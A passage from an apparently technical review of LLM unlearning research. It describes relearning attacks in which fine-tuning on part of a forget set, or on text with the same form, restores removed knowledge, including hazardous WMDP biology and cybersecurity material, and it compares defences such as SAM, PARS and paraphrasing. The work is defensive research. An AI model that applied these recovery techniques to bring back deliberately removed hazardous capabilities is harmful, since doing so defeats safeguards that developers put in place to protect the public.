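Fine-tuned facts are therefore often, but not always, easier to remove. TOFU and MUSE both test fine-tuned material, so a method that looks durable on them may not be durable on what a model learned in pretraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) treats TOFU and the news part of MUSE mainly as tests of undoing the influence of particular examples. It treats WMDP as a test of removing a broader capability, which may require more extensive changes to the weights.

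### Newer methods under the same test

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. Guo and colleagues ran RTT on their own new method, as did Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Both groups also tested RMU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing gives 25%. Each arrow goes from the score after unlearning to the score on held-out facts after RTT.

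| Study | Forget set | Original model | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Years | 63.2 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 29.9 → 64.9 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

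The RMU column largely repeats the 2024 result. In the first row, the unlearned model scored higher after RTT than the original model, probably because training on T also gives practice with the question format. That is why Deeb and Roger divided by the original model's accuracy after RTT. The original scores in the table were measured before RTT, so they can't be used to compute a comparable recovery rate.

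The new methods did much better. Guo and colleagues believe that with older methods, a few layers block the knowledge while the others keep it. They therefore pick the groups of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set, put them back into the original model and apply unlearning to them with all other layers frozen. Xiao and colleagues confine unlearning to changes in the model's internal activity that later training is slow to reverse. Their models lost very little general knowledge, scoring between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU, against 65.1% for the original model.

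One of the techniques they combined comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, which also offers an explanation for the 2024 failures. Across 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning, forgetting lasted when unlearning did no harm to the retain set, and was usually reversible when it did. A disruption of as little as 0.1% could be enough to make the forgetting reversible, and Deeb and Roger had allowed 5%. On this view, turning RMU up made no difference because it only added disruption.

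The new scores may make the methods look more durable than they are. The method of Guo and colleagues was less successful on Zephyr-7B, where RTT raised WMDP-Deduped accuracy from 23.6% to 42.7%, compared with 59.2% for the original model. Both teams were also testing their own methods, and a more determined tester might recover more. Deeb and Roger found that RepNoise, a technique meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, failed once they searched more widely for good training settings.

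Other studies have found that training on much less of the forget set can restore forgotten material, at least against older unlearning methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a three-billion-weight Llama model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten examples substantially restored its accuracy on the rest. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), one pass of training on similar but distinct data raised accuracy under most methods from below 40% to above 45%, compared with 35% for guessing. Accuracy under the paper's own method stayed below 40% after five passes.

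### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Failure to recover forgotten material can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, classify outcomes by recovery and by damage together. They measure accuracy E in the original model (weights θ₀), the unlearned model (θ_u) and the model after a brief further round of training (θ_r), and compute two drops:

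$$\Delta_u = E(\theta_0)-E(\theta_u), \qquad \Delta_r = E(\theta_0)-E(\theta_r)$$

Forgetting is *catastrophic* if Δ_u is large on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is *reversible* if Δ_r is close to zero on the forget set. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The relearning data came from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text, and was never larger than the forget set.

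Whether relearning restored a model's accuracy could depend on the learning rate used for unlearning. Xu and colleagues put Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model, through 100 successive unlearning requests with gradient ascent. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Relearning brought the two scores back to 80.0% and 65.0%. At six times that learning rate, both scores fell to zero and relearning raised them only to about 2%.

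The second outcome counts as irreversible, but it isn't the kind of removal that matters here, because the model had lost much of its ability to learn. It still scored 2% just after training on the forget set, whereas a model that had never seen that text could learn from it normally.

In the first run, the relearning data were the forget set itself, so the return to 80.0% reflects both recall and new learning. New learning is also evident in other runs, where accuracy on the forget set rose as high as 83.8%, above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had reorganized the model's internal representations in a helpful way. A simpler explanation is that the model had by then trained on the same text again. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence of suppression because the relearning data did not include that set, though the two sets cover similar material.

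In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues found no forgetting that was both irreversible and non-catastrophic, which is the outcome developers want, and relearning on even a tenth of the forget set restored performance. They then tried a method that changes only the most influential weights, and reported forgetting that was "seemingly irreversible" and not catastrophic. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after relearning on half of the retain set. In a second run, which used unrelated text for relearning, it rose from 27.8% to 31.5%. These results are evidence that the method resists untargeted relearning, but they don't show whether training on a few forgotten examples would have restored performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 10 to 14 points, which is a lot for a model that is supposed to be undamaged.

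### Who could exploit this

An obvious objection is that anyone who has the forgotten material doesn't need to recover it. Someone with the web page about Ilona Varga, for example, already knows where she was born. In Deeb and Roger's test, the person doing the recovery has 80% of the forgotten facts, which would be strange for a real attacker. *FIT to Forget* (2026) excludes attackers who have the whole forget set, on the grounds that the set is private.

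Someone may hold part of the forgotten material and want the rest. Suppose a developer unlearns 500 people's pages in one batch, and a data broker kept copies of 50. Training on those 50 might bring back details of the other 450. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes a similar attacker, who has kept a small subset of the forget set and can download the unlearned weights but not the original model. For hazardous subjects, the starting material is easier to get, since a forget set made of biology papers contains much that is in any library. It would be worrying if training on such ordinary facts could bring back dangerous ones. However, Deeb and Roger split their questions at random, so their results don't show that training on easily found facts brings back those that are hard to find.

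Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how useful recovery is to an attacker. The test includes the right answer among the options, and the tester knows which one it is. An attacker has to get the model to produce the answer without being shown it, and then cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) address the first of these difficulties. They fine-tuned unlearned models on part of the forget set that lacked certain keywords, and the models wrote the keywords anyway. In one case the training text named characters close to Hermione in the Harry Potter novels but never Hermione herself. Recovery became harder the further unlearning had moved the model from the original.

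Deeb and Roger use the test mainly to estimate what might be recovered by attacks that need none of the forgotten facts, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), rather than by an attacker who already has some of them. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a model that resists all the known ones may still fail against a new one. If RTT brings back most of the held-out answers, the information is still in the model and other methods might recover it, including fine-tuning by people who don't know the forget set exists.

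## Recovery through ordinary fine-tuning and later deletions

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text can make it give forgotten answers again, even when the text doesn't contain them. Researchers call this benign relearning. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own letters can unintentionally bring back material the developer removed.

### Fine-tuning on public text

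In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on text that anyone could collect or write would restore unlearned knowledge. For WMDP, they used paragraphs of general background that GPT had written from public articles, and checked that none directly answered a test question. They fine-tuned unlearned copies of Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B on these paragraphs, then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning. In another run, Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning with NPO and 5.08 after fine-tuning.

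These ratings probably overstate how much knowledge returned. GPT-4 judged the quality and relevance of each answer, so a fluent reply on the right subject could earn points even if it lacked the crucial fact. The unlearned models often wrote near-gibberish, which almost any fine-tuning on ordinary prose might repair. Without a retrained Zephyr for comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise in ratings came from repaired fluency.

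In a test on copyrighted text, a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights memorized an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, and unlearning then stopped it from continuing the passage. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on GPT-written facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that included no text from the excerpt. Its continuations then overlapped with the novel much more than they had before this fine-tuning, and some matched word for word. The model could not have learned the novel's exact wording from general facts about the characters.

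The researchers' explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each word in a text without breaking the associations between words. To test it, they had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", and unlearned the lists until the pair never appeared. Then they fine-tuned the model on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, after 17 steps of fine-tuning the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. It did so 23% of the time when the pair had occurred three times, and never when it had occurred once.

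Hu and colleagues also varied the relearning text. Lists of English women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. The team concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to what the model forgot. But a list of women's names resembles a list of men's names in form as well as in subject, so the similarity in form could explain the result equally well.

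### Topic or sentence form

BLUR, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, sorted relearning texts into high, medium and low relevance, and found that more relevant texts restored more of the forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of this advantage came from how the texts were compared. The texts differed in length and each model trained on its text once, so models with longer texts received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every text and compared the best score from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

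Yoon and colleagues used TOFU's invented authors to separate a question's topic from its form. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten of these authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name. One forgotten question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date in 1956 (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti). A question on the same topic asks in which city and country Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. A question of the same form asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei in 1991 (Hsiao Yun-Hwa).

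The topic set contained all the other questions about the forgotten authors, and the form set contained name questions about authors the model was supposed to remember. The researchers measured likeness of form by comparing characters:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and |s| is the length of string s. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the form set and 0.23 for the topic set. The form set was also more similar on two measures based on grammar.

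The form set restored far more than the topic set, even though the topic set contains the forgotten names in full and the form set never mentions them. In one series of measurements, the model gave none of the forgotten names at any point in 47 steps of training on the topic set, but it gave 20% of them after 11 steps on the form set and 80% after 23. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, a method that trains the model to match the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. A retrained model that had never seen the ten authors gave no forgotten names after training on either set, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights. The test has only about ten name questions, one for each author, but the gap is very large.

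The explanation is that nearly all the name answers open with some version of "The author's full name is", and Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed this opening more than the name itself. When they supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning.

Suppose the unlearned model starts its answer with the usual opening only once in 1,000 attempts, and gives the right name after that opening with probability 0.9. Overall, it gives the name this way with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so the unlearning appears to have worked. Training on the Taipei question and others like it might raise the probability of the opening to 0.95. Even if the probability of the name after the opening stays at 0.9, the model would now name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti about 86% of the time. Training on the birthplace question teaches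 a different opening, so it does little to recover the name.

Two further tests involved knowledge from pretraining, and their results are less clear. In the first, a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia improved little after training on passages about Harry, even though these contained the answers to five of the ten test questions. It improved a lot after training on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday. But its scores sometimes rose above the original model's, which suggests that practice at answering trivia accounted for part of the gain. In the second test, a model had unlearned a review article about two human enzymes, and researchers replaced the key terms in sentences from the article with unrelated words. Training on these nonsense sentences almost fully restored the model's answers, while practice on questions in the same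 format as the test did much less, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain the recovery. However, the altered sentences still named one of the enzymes, so they kept some of the topic as well as the form.

Yoon and colleagues ran the better controlled experiment, which shows that on TOFU, fine-tuning on data with a similar form can restore an answer when data on a similar topic doesn't. Topic may still matter in other cases, since the memorized Harry Potter passage came back after training on character summaries, which look nothing like a novel's prose. TOFU's questions are also unusually repetitive, so the effect of form is probably weaker on a forget set of varied articles.

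The dispute affects which fine-tuning data a developer needs to worry about. A company that sells fine-tuning through an interface can reject customers' data about a forgotten person, but it can't sensibly reject every question that asks for a name. The clinic's letters might all introduce patients with the same phrase, and if the forgotten page about Ilona Varga used a similar one, training on the letters could restore the model's knowledge of her birthplace. Training an adapter instead of the whole model wouldn't make this safer, since adapters recovered the names faster than full fine-tuning did in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Some experiments fine-tune unlearned models on ordinary data much further from the forgotten material, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

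### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning mostly suppresses a shared opening, a developer can try to remove the repetition first. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each forgotten question in a different style, discarded versions that changed the meaning or differed too little, and unlearned the rewritten set. The average similarity between these questions and the form set fell from 0.45 to 0.22. (Invariance training, by contrast, keeps the data and changes the unlearning objective to withstand later fine-tuning.)

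After 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on the form set brought back no names. Supplying the start of the answer drew out 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at later checkpoints. This second test is better evidence of unlearning than the failed fine-tuning alone, because it supplies the opening, so the model only has to produce the name. Unlearning with paraphrases by Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, worked nearly as well.

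The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it lost less of what it was meant to keep. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning the original questions. Both scores are poor, and the remedy has not yet been tested against a more varied set of relearning texts. However, it requires few resources, and any developer who holds the forget set can apply it.

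### Later requests and forgetting reversal

The developer can also bring forgotten material back by accident while handling a later deletion request. If Bob's request arrives after Alice's, the forget loss in the second unlearning run covers only Bob's data. The developer has already deleted Alice's data, so they aren't in the retain set either, and nothing in the objective keeps them suppressed.

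The retain loss may even help restore what the model knew about Alice, because it is further training and the retain set can contain text in the same form as hers. Yoon and colleagues took their form set from TOFU's retained authors. A developer who deletes a second group of TOFU authors with an ordinary retain loss would therefore be training on the same kind of questions that restored knowledge of the first group in their experiment.

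Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, measured such revivals in image classifiers, not language models. They call it forgetting reversal when accuracy on the data forgotten in round t is higher after a later round than it was just after round t:

$$\text{Acc}_t(D^{(t)}_{\text{forget}}) < \text{Acc}_{t+k}(D^{(t)}_{\text{forget}}), \qquad k \ge 1$$

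Each classifier unlearned three classes in each of three rounds. The classes were kinds of object in CIFAR-100 and individual people in VGGFace2, a set of face photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the first three classes after the first and second rounds. Retraining gives zero throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.3 → 68.8 | 36.3 → 92.4 |
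| Boundary Shrink (nearest wrong label) | 12.9 → 45.3 | 14.3 → 27.4 |
| SalUn (random labels, selected weights) | 1.3 → 16.1 | 0.7 → 37.8 |
| SCRUB | 1.3 → 2.0 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| SAFER (the new method) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

SalUn's result is the most worrying for a developer because the method would have passed a test on the day of the first deletion, but the second deletion partly reversed the first. Gradient ascent had not fully removed the classes to begin with. Another method, SSD, avoided reversal by ruining the classifier. Accuracy on the forgotten faces stayed at zero, while accuracy on the retained faces fell from 85% to 2% over the three rounds.

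Park and colleagues designed SAFER to keep the score for a forgotten image's true class below the score of some other class. This works when a deletion removes a whole class. They also tested SAFER on a classifier that sorts faces into age groups, with requests to forget 20 people at a time. This is closer to a real privacy request, because the age groups remain after the people's data is deleted. A classifier retrained without these people still guesses many of their age groups correctly, so successful forgetting would not reduce accuracy to zero. In the second and third rounds, SAFER's accuracy on the people it had already forgotten was higher than in the first round, and 12 to 14 points above the retrained classifier's. *CATA* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery of forgotten classes after later requests.

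A later deletion may not restore forgotten information in a language model as easily as it can in an image classifier. A classifier chooses from a short, fixed list of answers, so a small shift in the boundary between two classes can make it recognize a forgotten image again, whereas a language model has to produce a particular name or sentence.

### Repeated deletions in language models

An early test in MUSE had a seven-billion-parameter model unlearn 3.3 million tokens of news in four equal parts, one after another. With gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, performance on retained news tended to fall sharply as the requests accumulated. The test did not check whether the model had regained the first batch of articles after the later deletions.

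In a newer run of the same test, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that a model trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, lost 37.1% of its score on retained knowledge between the first request and the fourth. Adding a loss term that separates the model's internal activity on forgotten text from its activity on other text reduced this loss to 3.0%. But with the added term, forgetting weakened with each request, from 0.84 to 0.60 on the paper's scale, while it grew stronger under plain SimNPO. When the term was set to 0.3 of its usual weight, the model had lost most of its retained knowledge by the third request.

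Longer chains of deletions can do more harm. In *FIT to Forget*, a single deletion by gradient ascent barely affected Llama 3 8B, but after 25 requests accuracy had dropped quickly on both the forget set and the retain set. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a reason. Requests from different people often have similar content and structure, and the paper proves, under its assumptions, that unlearning one request makes a later, related one change the weights more. In its experiments, a chain of deletions did more damage than separate deletions that achieved about the same level of forgetting. This is a problem for deletion requests under privacy law, many of which will concern the same kind of record.

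The decline is not inevitable. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned 400 TOFU examples in five rounds, stayed close to the retrained model on the forget set, and performed decently on the rest. But five rounds on fine-tuned facts is a fairly easy test.

Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested four successive deletions on models that handle both images and text, and standard methods left the models producing repetitive nonsense. The paper instead proposes training a separate adapter for each deleted group to refuse questions about it. A second model checks every question and switches on the right adapter. Refusals and general performance stayed high across all four deletions. This could suit a developer that serves the model through an interface, but it removes nothing from the weights. Anyone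 who downloaded the base model could run it without the adapters.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence of revival in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten old books and then unlearned one book at a time. At each step they gave the model 100 tokens from a book and compared its continuation with the real one. Text from books unlearned earlier came back at some later steps under every unlearning method they tested. Some methods also made the model reproduce more text from books it had not been asked to forget than it had before any unlearning. The scores count overlapping words in sampled text, so some of the variation may be noise, but noise is a less likely explanation when every method shows it.

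Whether later deletions bring back forgotten material depends partly on the unlearning method, though. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) put language models through three successive deletions. Models unlearned with a version of gradient ascent tended to relearn what they had already forgotten, while the paper's own method, which targets only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set, kept it suppressed.

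*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far against the revival of forgotten facts. The researchers had three language models unlearn, in turn, four real subjects learned in pretraining: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A fact counted as forgotten only if no wording of the question drew it out, including indirect questions that never named the subject. After unlearning all four subjects with the paper's method, JensUn++, Llama 3.2 3B showed no knowledge of the first three but still knew 12% of the facts about the fourth. NPO left an average of 29% of the facts known across the four subjects. An earlier version of JensUn++ left 14%, but the model answered 77% of the questions about forgotten facts with gibberish.

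The training data may explain much of this. Peleg and colleagues used many paraphrases of each forgotten question, as Yoon and colleagues recommend. They also added questions of the same form about unrelated things to the retain set, so the model had to learn which facts to withhold instead of which sentences to avoid.

JensUn++ teaches the model to reply that it can't verify the information, so a score of zero shows only that the model doesn't give the answer. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, models trained to refuse recovered the forgotten names faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. When Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned all four subjects at once, JensUn++ held up better than the other methods. However, the fine-tuning data came from the same retain set that the models had seen during unlearning, and data from an outside user would be a harder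 test.

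## Why forgotten knowledge returns so quickly

In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, a model that had forgotten ten invented authors gave 80% of their names again after 23 steps of fine-tuning on questions about other people. Researchers have proposed four explanations for this fast recovery. Unlearning may change how a model looks up knowledge but leave the knowledge itself in the inner layers. It may leave the weights at a point where almost any small change reverses the unlearning, or too close to their original values. Or it may act mainly along the directions of the model's internal activity that further training restores first. Each explanation suggests a repair, and whether the repair works is some evidence for or against the explanation.

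### Knowledge left in the inner layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, where researchers think the model stores much of its factual knowledge. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the MLP's output as a weighted sum of stored vectors:

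$$M = m\,W_V$$

Each row of W_V is a value vector, which makes certain words more likely. The coefficients m, which the MLP computes from its input, set how strongly each value vector contributes. A model could stop giving an answer because its value vectors or coefficients have changed, or because attention no longer supplies the right information.

To find out which, Hong and colleagues made Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using text of the kind the models had seen in pretraining. They then returned one component at a time to its original state, in five neighbouring layers at once, and compared the model's next-token scores with the original model's:

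$$\text{Recovery} = 1-\frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here E is the mean squared difference from the original scores. Restoring the value vectors recovered less than 0.001, whichever layers the researchers chose. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers recovered at least 0.8, and restoring the coefficients and attention together recovered more than 0.9.

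The unlearned value vectors were evidently still usable, since they gave nearly the original output once they had the original coefficients. But the high scores partly reflect the original model's work. The restored coefficients came from running that model on the same question, so in the last layers they bring in much of what it had already worked out. Also, a value vector that favours the word "Szeged" isn't knowledge about Ilona Varga. A retrained model would have one too, because other pages mention the city. The link between Varga and Szeged may lie in the weights that compute the coefficients, which this experiment did not restore separately. The experiment therefore shows where unlearning acted more clearly than where the knowledge is.

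Similarly, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations before and after unlearning were almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. This pattern can't hold for every method, since RMU changes early layers in Zephyr-7B.

Speech models provide more direct evidence that traces in inner layers speed up relearning, although the forgetting was ordinary and not the result of unlearning. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. It later relearned German faster than a model whose first language had been English, so the advantage did not come just from having learned another language before. (Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment lacked such a control.) When the researchers swapped layers with a model that had never been trained on German, swapping the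 earliest layers reduced the advantage most.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical account of how a model can hide an answer it still holds. Let R be the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes a score for every possible next token Z. Let S be the sensitive information, and suppose that R shifts along some direction v depending on S. The average shift is μ_S, and random variation with variance τ² blurs it. Adding the same constant to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the output layer can ignore v if a step along v raises all scores equally. The number ε measures how far the output layer is from ignoring v completely. Under the paper's assumptions,

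$$I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where I is mutual information, C is the text so far and N(μ_S), the entropy power, measures how widely μ_S is spread. If μ_S follows a normal distribution with variance 3 and τ² = 1, the hidden state holds at least one bit about S. With ε = 0.01, the next token reveals at most about 0.0004 bits. Unlearning can therefore push ε toward zero and silence the model without touching the first bound.

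These bounds show only that hiding is possible. The first gives no information about a fact with a fixed list of possible answers, such as a birthplace, because the entropy power is then zero. The second holds the prompt fixed while the first does not, so they measure slightly different things.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of an unlearned model. Each probe was a new output layer that generated answers from that layer's activations. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. One question, drawn from MUSE's news articles, was the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 correctly answered 2005. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, probes generally recovered more knowledge than the models' own outputs revealed. RMU had passed an earlier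 test with probes that only chose between multiple-choice options, but probes that generated free text recovered a great deal from models unlearned with it.

The size of the leak is hard to judge because there was no probe on a model retrained without the forget set. A probe trained on most of the forget set learns the subject and the style of the answers, and even the retrained model scored 33.1 on MUSE's questions about the news articles.

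If hidden states leak, unlearning should act on them directly. Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), the paper's method, alternates between training probes to extract the forgotten text and training the model to defeat them:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|P|}L_{\text{probe}}(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$$

P is the set of probed layers, φ* is the best probes for the current weights θ, and β is the strength of the extra term. Because of the minus sign, the model's loss is lower when even the best probes do badly. The experiments used four probed layers and NPO as the forget loss.

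Reisizadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. A good deal of the forgotten material came back, though PARS slowed the recovery of some of it. On the MUSE news articles, the score for repeating text word for word rose from 0.9 to 26.8 with PARS and from 0.3 to 41.5 with plain NPO. The question-answering score rose from 40.1 to 45.3 with PARS and from 41.3 to 50.1 with NPO. On TOFU, PARS started lower than NPO, but both ended at 20.4. PARS added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two.

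### A steep region of the loss

Unlearning finds weights at which the forget loss is low. If that loss rises steeply all around them, a few steps of fine-tuning in almost any direction could bring the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore look for weights at which forgetting survives the worst small change δ:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

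The number ρ limits the length of the change, and λ weights the retain loss. Solving the inner problem exactly would be expensive, but for small ρ the loss rises fastest along its gradient, so the worst change is roughly

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert}$$

Substituting δ* into the forget loss gives approximately L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its steepness. In practice, each update moves the weights by δ*, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique researchers first developed to help models generalize.

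Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and tested it on Zephyr-7B, which answers about 64% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning. Guessing would get 25%. The table shows the model's score after fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set.

| Fine-tuning after unlearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 43 | 30 |
| 20 examples, 2 passes | 60 | 37 |
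| 20 examples, 3 passes | 63 | 41 |
| 40 examples, 1 pass | 61 | 50 |
| 60 examples, 1 pass | 63 | 55 |

SAM delayed recovery, and it also helped when the fine-tuning data were news, film reviews or school mathematics. Four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as adding random noise to the weights during unlearning or averaging the weights over training, also helped, but less. That makes steepness a more plausible cause than something specific to SAM. However, both models in the table had already lost much of their general knowledge, scoring 44% and 42% on MMLU, compared with about 58% normally for Zephyr-7B. SAM combined with RMU kept more general knowledge but resisted relearning less well.

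The paper's plots of the loss surface look much flatter with SAM, but they show random directions, and relearning doesn't move in a random direction. The protected region is also tiny. At a radius of ρ = 0.01, the largest change it covers, spread evenly over seven billion weights, alters each weight by about 0.0000001. A larger radius would cover more fine-tuning, but at ρ = 0.1 the disturbance interfered with unlearning.

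Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to SAM. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' news experiment, NPO with SAM scored 41.3 on word-for-word repetition after relearning and 50.1 on questions, practically the same as NPO alone. PARS scored 35% lower than SAM on the first measure and 10% lower on the second. (The paper's text gives reductions of 61% and 19%, which don't match its table.) Xiao and colleagues ran the held-out-facts test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with 100 passes of fine-tuning. Accuracy returned to 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it, compared with 57.6% for the original model. SAM seems to protect only against short fine-tuning, as one would expect from a method that covers only a small neighbourhood around the model's weights.

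### Weights that stay near the original

The unlearned model may also recover because its weights have hardly changed. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this idea on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. Their main forget set was unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier retrained without typical ones still recognizes them, so forgetting typical pictures changes little.

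The retrained classifier got just under half of the unusual aeroplanes right. Several unlearning methods reached about the same accuracy, so they appeared to have worked. But after every classifier was fine-tuned on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100% for methods such as SCRUB, while the retrained classifier's accuracy barely changed. This is unusually clear evidence of suppression, because the fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures and the results could be compared with a retrained model. Fine-tuning on new pictures instead of the retain set restored somewhat less accuracy, so returning to familiar training data seems to be part of the cause.

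Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance ‖θ_u − θ_0‖ between the unlearned and original weights. Methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted relearning better. The researchers also measured accuracy along the straight line between the two models:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

If accuracy stays high all along the line between two models, they are linearly connected, which suggests that they are variants of one solution. SCRUB's unlearned classifier was linearly connected to the original, but accuracy was very poor along part of the line between the original and the retrained classifier. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than linear connectivity did.

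An obvious way to make relearning harder is to move the weights further from the original ones. One method adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods, but the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new pictures. A third method, which creates a barrier on the line between the original and unlearned models without moving the weights very far, was less effective. Rounding the weights did not bring back the forgotten pictures, but it can bring back forgotten text in language models, so results from image classifiers don't always carry over.

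In language models, how far unlearning moves the weights is a poor guide to how much forgotten knowledge returns. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, unlearned parts of TOFU from Llama models with one and three billion weights, then fine-tuned them on forgotten and retained material together. Across the 30 unlearned models that still worked, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Excluding models unlearned with the paper's own method, it was −0.10. In the three-billion-weight model, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, by 1.51 and 1.49, but after relearning the score for forgotten material was 0.28 with NPO and 0.76 with RMU.

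Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so fine-tuning on retained text can hardly change a weight whose input is active only on forgotten text. An edit to such a weight should survive. They estimate how important the weight from input j to output i is for each kind of text, and check whether unlearning changed the right ones:

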